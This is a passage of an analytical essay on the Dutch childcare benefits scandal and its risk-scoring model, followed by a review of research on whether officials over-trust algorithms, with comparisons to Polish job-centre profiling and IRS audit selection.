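The way Deloitte and the office divided the work made it easy for both to miss problems. Koemans told the Parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening that Deloitte's people were in effect extra staff for the office's data team, and that they handled the statistics while the office handled everything else, including privacy and internal agreement about the model. He could not recall a document that set this out, and he agreed that the project had produced very few progress reports. He was sure that someone had assessed the model's effect on privacy,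 because an outside party had interviewed him for such an assessment, though he never saw the result. The office's team leader said that the office had made no such assessment. These two people at the centre of the project disagreed about whether a basic safeguard had existed, though they may have had different documents or periods in mind.

The slides call for caution because the inquiry describes them as an internal Deloitte document, and Koemans produced them when his firm's own role was under scrutiny. He testified that Deloitte had warned the office, but the slides do not show who there received the warning or what they did with it. Acting on it would also have had a limited effect. A freshly trained model would have more accurately picked out the applications that handlers considered erroneous, but an application with one missing signature would still have counted as an error, and the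 parent could still have lost the entire benefit.

### Decide first, hear the parent later

In January 2011 the office's policy staff sent the managers a plan for the year's checks. With careless applicants, the office would intervene more often on its own initiative. It would question people less often before acting, and they would more often have to object afterwards. The staff wanted efficiency to count for more and expected the emphasis on fraud to improve compliance.

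A handler working this way can treat a decision as provisional. There is less reason to investigate first if the handler expects the parent to object to a mistake and a colleague to correct it. The plan was not followed exactly, since handlers later wrote to about 70 per cent of the childcare applicants the model selected. But the letter that asked for missing papers and stopped the benefit at the same time followed the same logic.

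The process could only have been fair if objections were decided quickly. The law allowed six weeks for a decision, but in the cases the model selected, the average was about four months, and the Tweede Kamer's inquiry found that some objections waited up to eighteen months. By then the office had often stopped the benefit, and a parent who could no longer pay for daycare might have to give up work to look after the child. Officials regularly skipped the hearing and did not reconsider the whole decision. Roeland Cooijmans, a judge in Rotterdam who saw the results of the procedure, described little investigation of the facts and no assessment of whether the outcome was proportionate, because the all-or-nothing rule left no other outcome to consider.

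Delays in deciding objections also deprived handlers of feedback. A handler who wrongly stopped a benefit might have processed hundreds of other files before a colleague in another department reversed the decision. Most parents never objected, and handlers could not tell whether those parents had been caught claiming wrongly, had given up or had not understood the letter.

As early as February 2010, the National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies, ruled that the office had acted improperly in how it informed parents, childminders and agencies during a fraud investigation. It had suspended the benefits of parents who used a suspect childminding agency, without warning them or having any specific suspicion against them individually. Its later letters did not tell them that they could object. His successor described similar treatment in a 2017 report. In 2014 the office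 had stopped the benefits of nearly all of 232 parents who used a single agency, demanded repayment for three years and prevented them from applying again. Many objected but could not argue their case, because the office had not told them which documents were missing or wrong. The office then fell far behind with the objections and did not tell the parents about the delay.

The same case prompted the clearest internal warning. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, then a legal adviser at the Benefits Office and now the state secretary responsible for compensation, wrote a memo concluding that the office had acted culpably and should compensate the parents. Her superiors set it aside, and it became public only in 2020. The office had received both her advice and the Ombudsman's criticism about the same families more than three years earlier.

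Both documents concerned a group investigation in which officials had judged parents by the agency they used. Neither dealt with the risk classification model. If managers had accepted the advice, 232 families would have received help much sooner, and the office might have reconsidered how it treated missing documents in general. But a handler working through the model's monthly list would probably have noticed no difference at first.

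### Officials who followed the court, and a court that trusted officials

Parents who lost their objection could go to a district court, and from there to the judicial division of the Raad van State, the highest court for these cases. The division upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Its chair, Bart Jan van Ettekoven, told the Tweede Kamer's inquiry that the early cases had involved large gaps between what parents received and what they could account for. In one case from around 2011, parents had received €60,000 in a year and could account for €1,600. Demanding full repayment in such a case is harsh but not absurd. The division had also read the general article on recovery strictly in a 2008 rent benefit case, in line with its approach to subsidies. It kept to this strict reading even as the gaps in the childcare cases shrank over the years.

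A case from June 2016 shows how small the disputed amounts became. A father had childcare costs of €9,589.20 and received €8,313 in benefit, so his own share was €1,276.20. He could not fully document the last €296.20. He showed that he had withdrawn €290 in cash, and the childminder signed a statement that he had paid €296. The division ruled against him because he had no receipts.

In that case, the office had asked the division to approve a slightly milder line, under which it would overlook "rounding differences". But the office measured the difference against the parent's own share of the childcare cost instead of the total. The missing amount was 23 per cent of the father's share, which made it a serious shortfall. It was 3 per cent of the total cost, and by that measure it might well have passed as a rounding difference.

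Some judges in Rotterdam and The Hague disagreed and ruled several times that parents who had paid most of their costs should keep part of the benefit. The division overturned these decisions whenever the office appealed, and from 2015 the lower courts made almost no such rulings. In February 2014 two Rotterdam judges raised the problem at an informal meeting with members of the division. Cooijmans recalled that "you could hear a pin drop". The only answer the judges got was the next ruling on appeal, which rejected their court's arguments without further explanation.

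In later accounts, the judges put much of the blame on what officials had told them. Van Ettekoven said the tax administration's files were seriously deficient, especially in the early years. When judges asked how parents would manage, the office's representatives replied that parents could have a payment plan suited to their means and would be free of the debt after 24 months, unless they were guilty of intent or gross negligence. Thousands of people could not get such a plan because they had been labelled this way. In practice, the office also deducted the debt from families' other benefits, and when it calculated what they could pay, it ignored some of their existing debts, such as student loans. A working group of district court judges acknowledged in 2021 that only a small minority of their colleagues had departed from the strict line.

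Misleading information is a fair excuse for the division not knowing how the office collected its debts. It is a weaker excuse for upholding the rule that parents owed the full amount, since the division saw that rule applied in every ruling and the Rotterdam judges had told it the consequences. On 23 October 2019 the division reversed its position and held that the office could award a proportionate benefit and reduce what it reclaimed. Because the statute had not changed, the inquiry concluded that it had always allowed this, and criticised the division for still refusing to admit that its earlier position was a mistake.

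Van Ettekoven and Cooijmans both maintained that the office could always have been milder than the rulings required, but the office believed it could not. After the ruling that ended the milder plan for parents from De Appelbloesem, finance ministry officials told the state secretary that they were simply following the law. Blankestijn later kept to the strict line despite serious objections among his staff, partly because he felt bound by the case law and partly because the social affairs ministry would not allow an exception. The ruling of June 2016 supports him, since it stated that the law had no provision for reducing a recovery. So officials applied the rule because of the court's approval, which the court had given partly because officials assured it that parents would be all right.

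After these rulings, an employee who found it outrageous to reclaim €18,000 over a €500 gap could be told that the country's highest court had considered the point and disagreed. That gave handlers a strong reason to stop arguing about the consequence of a gap. It did not justify failing to ask whether the gap existed, and the rulings do not explain why handlers so often treated an unanswered letter as the end of an inquiry.

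### What the two parliamentary reports blame

The 2020 committee concluded that the handling of childcare benefit had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and blamed the legislature and the courts as well as the tax administration. The 2024 inquiry agreed, and attributed the failures to thirty years of fraud policy, savings targets, and a parliament that questioned bad laws well but still passed them. Members of parliament have disputed how to share the blame. In the debate on the inquiry, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Rapport van de parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening*, the Labour–Green member Stultiens listed warnings that nobody had heeded. In 2005, for example, the Raad van State's advisers had asked for a clause allowing exceptions in cases of hardship, and in 2011 they had urged the government to use the word "fraud" only for deception. Stultiens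 argued that some members had seen the danger but that cabinets had wrongly reassured the rest.

Neither report makes the risk classification model its main explanation. The 2024 inquiry gives it more attention and treats the resulting unequal selection as a violation of rights in itself, but says risk-based checks can work if an agency tests its indicators and also checks people at random. The campaign group Controle Alt Delete complained that the inquiry had paid too little attention to ethnic profiling, and Stultiens put this criticism to the committee.

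Academic writers often give the algorithm a larger role. Bouwmeester (2023), in *System failure in the digital welfare state*, describes an anti-fraud policy based on an algorithm that wrongly treated some 26,000 people as deliberate frauds. This overstates what the model did, since it selected only about one in eight of the recognised victims, and case handlers made the decisions. The article is about how parliament and the courts failed to restrain the government, so it uses the algorithm more to introduce the scandal than to explain it.

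The parliamentary reports are also limited as explanations of what handlers did. The inquiry committee said in its written answers that it had not investigated the intentions of the people involved (Tweede Kamer). It heard directors, team leaders, ministers, judges and parents. It can show that the office put pressure on its staff, but linking that pressure to a particular decision on a particular file is mostly inference.

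### Which of these features mattered?

Rigid instructions, targets, slow objection procedures and strict courts were all present in the childcare benefits scandal, but a single case cannot establish which of them caused it, because nobody can see what would have happened if one had been missing. Investigators also tend to look for faults after a disaster and find them. Many agencies have rigid instructions and slow complaint procedures but never ruin anyone.

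Comparing dates helps a little.

| Feature | In place from | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive checks before the final award | 2008 | 2019–2020 |
| Instructions staff could not depart from | 2009 or earlier | Not clear |
| Court approval of full recovery | 2012 or earlier | October 2019 |
| Risk classification model | April 2013 | November 2019 |
| Business case | Summer 2013 | Targets reported for 2014 to 2018 |

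The office was blocking payments on suspicion by 2009, and in 2010 the Ombudsman criticised how it informed the parents affected. Neither the model nor the business case can therefore have started the practice, though either could have spread it to more families. The end of the period is less informative because almost everything changed at once. Van Ettekoven said that hardly any disputes about recovering childcare benefit have reached his court since October 2019. The ruling might explain this, but within weeks the office also stopped using the model and, in most cases, stopped assessing whether parents requesting new payment plans had acted with intent or gross negligence. It also halted the intensive checks in 2019 and 2020 because the safeguards were inadequate, according to the Dutch cabinet's *Brief van de minister van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2024).

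Bouwmeester compares the Dutch case with Australia's Robodebt and with scandals in Michigan and Norway. In Michigan, an automated system falsely accused 34,000 people of unemployment fraud, and the state demanded as much as $187,000 from some of them. In Norway, the welfare agency misread European rules on benefits abroad for years. It wrongly reclaimed money from at least 2,400 people, and courts wrongly convicted about 80 of fraud. The Norwegian case suggests that officials and courts can do this kind of damage without an algorithm. All four cases combined strict enforcement with weak outside control. But the comparison includes no cases in which weak control did no harm, so it cannot show how dangerous weak control is. Bouwmeester says that the similarities deserve a fuller study.

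Dutch agencies applied the same law in different ways. A 2013 act on social security fraud set fines at 100 per cent of the money wrongly received. UWV, the agency for unemployment and disability benefits, enforced it strictly under pressure from the social affairs ministry. The Tweede Kamer's inquiry noted with some surprise that the Sociale Verzekeringsbank, which pays state pensions and child benefit, and several municipalities found room in the act to treat individual cases differently. All of them worked in the same political climate, so a harsh law and public anger about fraud do not fully determine what officials do. What an agency's ministry and managers allow also seems to matter. The size of this effect is unknown, because the inquiry gives no figures for how often the Sociale Verzekeringsbank and the municipalities were lenient, and the agencies deal with different people.

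The courts differed too. The Centrale Raad van Beroep, the highest court for social security, ruled in November 2014, at its first opportunity, that fines under the act had to be proportionate. UWV changed its practice immediately and wanted to revise all 66,000 fines it had already imposed. The minister let it revise only 6,000, partly because of the cost. Parents with childcare debts waited almost five more years for a similar ruling from the court that heard their appeals. An earlier ruling would probably have made many of their debts much smaller, even if handlers had kept reading flagged files the same way.

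## Do experiments find that civil servants over-trust algorithms?

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with civil servants. None found automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine against the evidence more than one would follow a person. The researchers gave two groups identical cases and changed only the source of the advice. This comparison is useful because old files and testimony cannot show what a case handler would have done with the same application if a person had picked it instead of a computer.

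### Which teacher should go?

Participants played board members of a Dutch secondary school that had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. A table showed a personnel officer's short written assessment of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. The researchers described the score as 95 per cent accurate. They told half the participants that a machine-learning algorithm had produced it and the other half that consultants had.

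The teachers' scores were 4, 6 and 8, and the teacher with the 4 never had the worst written assessment. For example, Verhagen might have a 4 and a glowing assessment, while Jansen had an 8 and a critical one. Participants who dropped Verhagen followed the score, and those who dropped Jansen followed the personnel officer. The scenario was based on the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job over an algorithm's score despite a good record.

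The first two studies used ordinary citizens from an online panel, because volunteers and parents can sit on Dutch school boards. The third used civil servants from ministries, municipalities, provinces, water boards, defence and the police.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2020 | March 2020 | February 2021 |
| Participants | 605 citizens | 904 citizens | 1,345 civil servants |
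| Followed the score when it came from an algorithm | 11.5% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Followed the score when it came from consultants | 11.9% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.96 (0.58–1.58) | 1.16 (0.75–1.80) | 0.54 (0.34–0.83) |

Civil servants followed the score less often when it came from an algorithm (4.8%) than when it came from consultants (8.6%). The odds of following the score are the share of participants who followed it divided by the share who did not, so the odds ratio between the algorithm and consultant groups is (4.8 ÷ 95.2) ÷ (8.6 ÷ 91.4), or 0.54. Automation bias would give a ratio above 1. Among citizens, the differences were small enough to be chance. The abstract describes the third study as "supporting our prior findings as to automation bias", which is easy to misread because the prior finding was that there was no automation bias.

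These results rule out a large bias but not a modest one. When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc pooled the two groups of citizens, 11.1 per cent followed the algorithm and 10.5 per cent followed the consultants, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio reached 1.48. The true effect of naming an algorithm could therefore be as large as a rise from 10.5 to nearly 15 per cent.

### The surname El Amrani

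The second and third studies also tested selective adherence, in which people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. For about half the participants, the researchers gave the teacher with the lowest score the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. The analysis included only participants of Dutch descent.

| Dropped the teacher with the lowest score | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
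|---|---|---|
| **Citizens (792)** | **8.6%** | **12.3%** |
| Score from an algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Score from consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| **Civil servants (1,203)** | **8.3%** | **5.0%** |
| Score from an algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Score from consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Citizens were more likely to follow a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan surname (odds ratio 1.50). The evidence is fairly weak, because if the surname made no difference, a gap this large would turn up about 4 times in 100 in the expected direction and about 8 times in 100 in either direction. When the researchers left out people who had not read the task properly, the gap also shrank, to 9.5 against 7 per cent.

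Nearly all of the difference came from participants who thought consultants had produced the score. Among those who thought an algorithm had produced it, the difference was one percentage point. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc treat selective adherence as common to both sources because the contrast between them could be due to chance. That is a reasonable reading of the test, but it leaves very little direct evidence that anyone followed an algorithm selectively. The researchers had expected an algorithm to make the bias worse by giving prejudice a neutral-looking excuse, but the difference was smaller for the algorithm than for the consultants.

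Research on American judges gives the idea more support. A 2011 reform in Kentucky made risk scores mandatory in pretrial detention decisions. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc summarise a study by Stevenson in which judges were more likely to override a low score for a Black defendant than a similar score for a white one. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a related study by Albright, in which judges more often replaced the recommended bail conditions with harsher ones when the defendant was Black. Both studies examined real court decisions, but defendants who look comparable in the records may have differed in ways a judge could see.

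### Why the civil servants answered differently

The survey of civil servants ran from 2 to 22 February 2021, a few weeks after the Dutch cabinet resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. A third of the participants named the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made participants wary both of algorithms and of discriminating. They cite the 498 participants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms. Of these, 6.9 per cent followed the algorithm and 8.8 per cent followed the consultants, a gap that could be due to chance. But participants who knew and those who didn't may differ in many other ways, and any gap is harder to detect in a smaller group.

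Another possibility is that professional training makes civil servants more impartial than the public. The researchers doubt this, because other studies have found discrimination among trained officials. It also fits the data poorly, since these participants favoured the teacher with the Moroccan surname instead of treating the two teachers alike.

The civil servants may also have given the answers they thought would look good. The survey was anonymous, but a government-owned research programme ran the panel. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc consider this plausible but still think it more likely that the scandal had changed how civil servants thought. Their data cannot separate the two explanations, because a scandal about discrimination gives people reason both to avoid discriminating and to be seen avoiding it. Testing a group of civil servants before the scandal would have shown whether responses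 had changed, but not why.

### From a school board to the Benefits Office

Automation bias means either ignoring evidence that contradicts an algorithm or failing to look for it. The experiments tested only the first, because participants had the contrary evidence in front of them. At the Benefits Office, handlers had to get any such evidence from parents, who often did not reply. When a handler then stopped the benefit, the file contained no bank statement to overlook.

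The participants also had to drop somebody, whereas a handler could have left every parent's benefit alone. So the experiments measured which of two opinions people preferred, not how readily they would punish someone. Between 77 and 89 per cent dropped the teacher the personnel officer had criticised, although they could not visit a lesson or question the officer. If deference means acting against someone without checking the facts, most participants deferred to the personnel officer.

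Unlike handlers at the Benefits Office, the participants had no work instructions, savings target or supervisor. Each made one decision about fictional people, whereas a handler made hundreds of decisions. The participants also saw the risk score itself, which most handlers never did.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that officials might become more deferential as they get used to algorithms. They suggest that pilots and medical staff, among whom automation bias is well documented, trust their devices because they use reliable ones every day. Handlers had years to get used to the model, and its high correction rate would have made it look reliable.

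The experiments make it less likely that officials generally over-trust computers even when there is clear evidence to the contrary, as one version of the usual account holds. The office's file study also suggests this is less likely, since handlers rarely stayed suspicious of parents whose papers were in order. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc nevertheless present the scandal as an illustration of selective adherence, with officials unlikely to override flags that matched a stereotype, which may have happened but has not been tested.

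### Officials with real scores

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a risk score on child protection workers in a large Colorado county. Each weekday morning, teams of about five had only minutes to decide whether to investigate each report of abuse or neglect. From November 2020 to March 2022, Grimon and Mills randomly divided the reported households, with 4,681 children, into two groups. For one group, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of entering foster care within two years. A score of 20 meant a 48 per cent chance, and 15 meant 14 per cent.

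The teams noted the score in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could see it, but they did not simply obey it. Access to the tool did not lead them to investigate high-scoring children more often, and they investigated about the same share of children overall. Yet hospital admissions for injuries were 21 per cent lower among the children whose scores they could see. The teams' notes suggest that the score saved them effort on the family's history and left more attention for recent changes. The main measure of harm, an index of several kinds of hospital visit, fell by only 0.05 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant.

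The Colorado office had set up the tool to prevent deference. It trained workers with examples not to decide on the score alone, and let them choose whether to consult it. Workers knew what information went into the score and what the caller had just alleged, which the algorithm did not use. The whole team had to agree on a decision. The trial shows that officials can use a score sensibly under these conditions, but not what they would do in an office where disagreeing with a selection meant extra work or trouble with a manager.

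Tax inspectors in Senegal seem to have trusted an algorithm too little, if anything. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which inspectors chose half of the country's annual audit programme and a risk-scoring algorithm chose the other half. The audits chosen by the algorithm were 17 percentage points less likely to take place and detected 47 per cent less evasion. The researchers attribute this to the inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and the limits of the data. Inspectors may also have worked harder on the cases they had picked themselves, which would have made the algorithm look worse than it was. The experiment measured inspectors' willingness to start an audit and the evasion they found, but not whether they presumed guilt once they had opened a file.

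Courts provide a third test. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and risk tools, reports that the first randomised field trial, with a sample of 1,891, found no effect on decisions. Grimon and Mills point out that this trial involved a single judge. The review concludes that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance, but notes that good studies cover only a few tools, mostly in the United States. Judges are also much more independent than a temporary employee in a benefits office.

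### How often Polish caseworkers said no

Polish job centres had a system much closer to the Dutch situation. From 2014, a counsellor interviewed each unemployed person and filled in a 24-question form, and a computer program sorted the person into one of three profiles. About a third ended up in the third profile, which excluded them from most forms of help. The counsellor could change the result.

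Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* quotes ministry statistics showing that counsellors altered the profile in only 0.58 per cent of cases, although 49.3 per cent of them had done so at least once. The two figures are compatible because the average counsellor was responsible for 234 people. At that caseload, 0.58 per cent is about 1.4 changes per counsellor, or just under three for each counsellor who had made any.

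This may be weaker evidence of deference than it looks, because accepting the profile took no effort, while changing it required a written justification that the ministry could inspect. Many clerks did treat the computer as the definitive decision-maker, according to HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018). But the program also displayed a warning that it registered all changes, and interviews lasted only 5.2 minutes on average in December 2014. A clerk who disagreed with one profile in five might still have changed very few.

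The low figure also does not reflect some of the counsellors' own judgements, because they typed in most of the answers that the program scored. The form listed 22 possible reasons why someone found it hard to get work, but homelessness was not one of them. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that they chose "too much competition" when the real problwas the lack of an address. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. Counsellors who steered the answers did not need to override the result, and some of this steering made things worse for the person being profiled.

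Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues from the Polish case that researchers have focused on caseworkers' mental limitations and neglected their surroundings, including policy, organisation, professional norms and the technology itself. The Polish figures fit this argument well. However, administrative obstacles do not always stop staff from overriding an algorithm. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* also describes earlier research in which staff overrode mistaken risk scores even when a supervisor had to approve the change.

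### Separating trust from obedience

To tell trust in a score from obedience to a procedure, an experiment would have to vary both. Suppose that handlers work through old childcare applications that independent lawyers have already found to be sound. Some files carry a high risk score and others carry none. Some handlers must write a justification whenever they leave a benefit alone, and others must write one whenever they stop it. With invented numbers, the two explanations predict these results:

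| Wrongful stops per 100 sound files | If handlers trust the score | If handlers follow the easiest procedure |
|---|---|---|
| High score, must justify leaving the benefit alone | 30 | 30 |
| High score, must justify stopping it | 30 | 10 |
| No score, must justify leaving the benefit alone | 10 | 30 |
| No score, must justify stopping it | 10 | 10 |

Both explanations predict 30 wrongful stops in the first row. Conditions at the Polish job centres resembled those in that row, and conditions at the Benefits Office largely did too, so their records cannot show which explanation is right. A test for automation bias in the strict sense would need another set of files, labelled as picked by a colleague.

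Some files should lack a document that the handler could get by phone, so that the researchers could see which handlers call. The experiment would also need roughly 700 files with valid claims in each condition to reliably distinguish 10 wrongful stops per 100 such files from 15, and more in practice because decisions by the same handler tend to be similar.

Mixing files with and without scores could distort the results. A handler who sees high scores on half the files may start to treat the other half as cleared. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) argues that features of an experiment's design can change how judges respond to a score, and discusses experiments that randomise at two levels. Here, researchers could give some handlers scores on most of their files and others on only a few, choosing the files at random. The experiment would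 also have to run for months, so that handlers had time to learn what a flag usually led to.

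## How does the US tax agency select returns for audit, and do its examiners question the selection?

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has used a statistical score to pick tax returns for audit since 1969. For decades, an employee then reviewed each high-scoring return and decided whether to audit it. Low-paid workers who claim a tax credit go through a different system, in which a computer picks the returns. If they never answer the IRS's letter, software can refuse the credit without an employee opening the file.

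Much like the Benefits Office, the IRS must find errors among millions of claims, many from poor families with complicated households, and it can check very few. For 2014 it audited about one return in 190.

### A score followed by a human decision

The older method uses the discriminant function score. A higher score means that a return is a better candidate for audit, according to *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for the IRS (TIGTA). The IRS builds the score from audits of randomly chosen taxpayers, in which examiners check almost every line of the return.

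Discriminant analysis looks for the weights that best separate returns that turned out to be wrong from those that did not. In its simplest form, the score is a weighted sum, as in the Dutch model but without the conversion to a number between 0 and 1. The IRS keeps the details secret. In an invented example, the score is 100 times the share of business income spent on vehicles plus 50 times the share given to charity. Luis, a plumber who spends 40 per cent on vehicles and gives away 2 per cent, scores 41. A plumber who spends 10 per cent on vehicles and gives away the same share scores 11.

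The random audits give the IRS a fair picture of how often ordinary people make mistakes, which the Benefits Office may never have had. Even if examiners have suspected plumbers for years, a random sample will include plumbers only in proportion to their numbers. But examiners still judge the returns, so random selection cannot remove a habit of judging one group's paperwork more harshly.

Under instructions from the IRS (2023), planning staff work out how many high-scoring returns they need and order them, and the computer delivers the highest-scoring returns first. The next step used to be classification, in which an experienced employee read each return. Under the 2007 IRS manual, classifiers had to decide whether the agency should examine the return, on what issues, and how. If nothing looked wrong, they stamped it and put it with the returns "accepted as filed". In *Interim Guidance*,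 Hicks (2012), the agency's director of examination, told managers to review each classifier's work.

Suppose a computer selects Luis's return, and the IRS classifier reviewing it sees that he bought a van that year, which explains the vehicle costs. The classifier accepts the return without an audit, and Luis never learns that the computer selected it. A Dutch case handler could also let a selected application through without writing to the parent, but by then the office was already withholding the money.

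Instructions cannot show how often classifiers rejected the computer's choice. One indirect sign that they did not simply follow it is that IRS managers told TIGTA that different employees got different results from the same pool of returns. Employees who all followed the score would have agreed more. But the employees may have disagreed about which items to audit rather than whether to audit a return.

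### A model in place of the classifiers

The IRS replaced this step with a machine-learning model for individual returns, partly because of the inconsistency and partly because classifying kept examiners away from audits. The agency moved 14 classifiers to examination work and estimated that they would add about $26 million a year in tax assessments.

The model learns how the lines on a tax return usually relate to each other, using nearly all the individual returns for the year. It then calculates an expected amount for each line the taxpayer filled in and compares it with the amount reported. If people with income like Luis's typically claim $9,000 in vehicle costs and he claims $36,000, that line gets a high risk score. The examiner receives the three most suspicious items along with the return. The examiner and a manager can drop any of them or add others.

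An examiner who knows that the problem is vehicle costs can ask Luis about the van. Dutch handlers had to check the whole application because nobody told them what had looked wrong. But the new process seems to have weakened the earlier check on whether a return needs an audit at all. Every return has three items that differ most from what the model expects, even if all three are correct. An examiner can still discard all three, but only after receiving the return as a case.

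TIGTA recommended that the IRS use the results of finished audits to improve the model, and suggested comparing the issues the model recommends with those examiners pursue. The IRS already has the necessary data in its computers. This comparison would come closer than anything published so far to measuring whether examiners question the selection, though close agreement could mean either that the recommendations were good or that examiners deferred to them.

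The IRS may already have better evidence from a controlled trial, run before it introduced the model, that compared the model with human classifiers. The agency could use the trial to test for automation bias among its staff if examiners knew whether a colleague or a computer had chosen the items, and if it recorded how often they dropped the items in each group. TIGTA describes the trial only as a comparison of performance.

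The evidence that the IRS does not audit every return a model picks is firmer for large businesses. For tax year 2021, a model and a team of experts identified high-risk returns from large partnerships, and 150 went on to classification. By April 2024 the IRS had selected 79 of those for audit. It may have dropped some of the other 71 because it lacked staff, not because anyone disagreed with the model. In another programme, for companies with assets of $10 million to $250 million, classifiers review a model's selections without seeing its scores.

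Examiners also clear many of the companies they do audit. An earlier TIGTA audit found that nearly half of the corporate returns selected by an older scoring method closed with no change. Examiners who assumed that every flagged return was faulty would not have cleared so many. But companies can pay accountants and lawyers to answer the agency's questions, so their audits are weak evidence of how an examiner treats a single parent who is missing a school letter.

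### The Dependent Database

The earned income tax credit is the largest cash programme for poor families in the United States, worth about $64 billion a year to some 31 million households. It tops up the earnings of low-paid workers, and if the credit is larger than the tax they owe, the IRS pays them the difference. In 2014 the maximum was $496 for a worker without children and $6,143 for one with three or more.

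Most of the difficulty concerns children. A child must be related to the claimant in one of several ways and live with them for more than half the year. A boy who spends 183 nights of the year with his aunt may count for her claim, but with 182 nights he would not. The Dutch all-or-nothing rule was similarly abrupt, but it was officials' own reading of the law, whereas Congress wrote the residence test into the statute.

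About three-quarters of the claimants whom the IRS audited for 2014 had come through a system called the Dependent Database. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains how it selects returns:

1. The IRS decides in advance how many audits of each type it will do, using a planning tool and the results of earlier audits.
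2. As returns come in, the system applies a set of rules. It compares the children on each return with child support and custody records and with a Social Security file that links children to their birth parents. If the records contradict the return, it flags the return.
3. A second model gives each flagged return a risk score.
4. The system ranks the returns and selects from the top until it has filled the planned number.

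The employees who examine the returns do not help write the rules. This separation prevents an examiner's personal suspicion from becoming a rule, which could happen at the Benefits Office. It also means that an examiner who keeps seeing the same false alarm has to persuade another department to fix it.

The records used to select returns can flag valid claims. If an aunt is raising her nephew, the Social Security file will list his parents but not her, although the law allows her to claim the credit. Custody records may be out of date because parents have to report changes themselves. In 2011 the IRS concluded that the custody records were not reliable enough to justify withholding credits through its quicker procedure for arithmetical and clerical errors, but it continued to use them to choose whom to audit before paying refunds. The distinction is reasonable if an audit establishes the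 facts, but it means much less if the claimant never replies and loses the credit anyway.

The scoring model that the IRS used from 2009 to 2024 contained 44 rules for predicting that an audit would change a return, each with a confidence value. It combined the total of those values with the number of rules that a return had triggered. Under some conditions, a return that triggered all the same rules as another, plus extra ones, could get a lower score. Averaging the values would have this effect. If one return triggers a single rule worth 0.9, and another triggers that rule and a second one worth 0.5, their averages are 0.9 and 0.7, so the second return ranks lower.

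GAO also found that some risk scores in the Dependent Database differed by sex and that nobody had updated them since the system started in 2001. It warned that the difference could skew selection but did not measure whether it had. The IRS's annual review did not systematically cover every rule and assumption. Examiners see only the returns that the system selects, so a score can be out of date for two decades without any of them noticing.

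### Audits without an examiner

The IRS conducts nearly all of these audits by post. In these correspondence audits, it asks the taxpayer for proof, such as school or medical records showing that a child lived at the address. About two-thirds of the audits of credit claimants for 2014 took place before the IRS had paid the refund, so those claimants had to wait for the money.

The IRS manual describes software called Automated Correspondence Exam, which opens certain cases, tracks deadlines, sends the formal notice and closes the case. An examiner becomes involved when the taxpayer replies. If no reply comes, examiner involvement is, in the manual's words, "eliminated entirely". After an examiner has considered a reply, the case can usually go back to the software for closing.

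No official saw the flag in such a case, so it makes little sense to ask whether one deferred to it. The agency had decided beforehand that a flag and no reply would be enough to refuse the credit. The people who designed the process were the ones who deferred. Training examiners to be more sceptical would not help Denise if the agency sent the letter to her old flat.

From 2017 to 2022, between 25 and 36 per cent of Dependent Database audits ended because the taxpayer did not respond. In the Dutch case, 43 per cent of the childcare applicants whom handlers asked for documents sent none. Neither agency can say how many of the people who did not respond were entitled to the money.

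The IRS judges its audit selection mainly by the no-change rate, the percentage of audits that leave a return as it was. It tries to keep this rate low so as not to bother honest people. The IRS records a change when it refuses a refund because nobody replied, when the taxpayer's documents fall short, or when the taxpayer never signs the final report, so it counts these audits as successes. GAO calls them default audits, and in 2023 about 60 per cent of them involved no reply at all.

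Two invented types of claim, with 1,000 audits each, illustrate how the measure can mislead.

| | Claims by relatives | Claims by parents |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 500 | 100 |
| Reply, and the examiner finds an error | 300 | 650 |
| Reply, and the examiner finds no error | 200 | 250 |
| **Official no-change rate** | **20%** | **25%** |
| **No-change rate among those who replied** | **40%** | **28%** |

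By the official measure, claims by relatives are the better audit target, because only 20 per cent of those audits leave the return unchanged. Among people who replied, however, claims by relatives were correct much more often. A planner who relies on the official rate will send more letters to relatives next year. Many of them will not answer, so the results will appear to confirm the choice.

GAO warned that the IRS could be selecting returns in this way, because it uses past results to plan new audits. But the no-change rate is only one of four objectives in the planning tool, and officials said that in recent years they had prioritized the money that audits protect or recover. That may not solve the problem, because a refund withheld from someone who never replied presumably counts as money protected. Officials also said that different priorities tended to produce similar plans.

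Some evidence supports the IRS. Its officials told GAO that earlier research had not found many eligible people among those who failed to reply, although they accepted that there were some. They also said that Black taxpayers were less likely than others to reply, but that counting a failure to reply as an error overstated the error rate by a similar amount for Black and other taxpayers. It is hard to be confident in these claims because they concern people who do not answer the agency's questions.

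The Dutch correction rate had the same weakness. In both countries, the tax agency could appear more accurate by selecting people who had trouble answering its letters.

### Race and the choice of target

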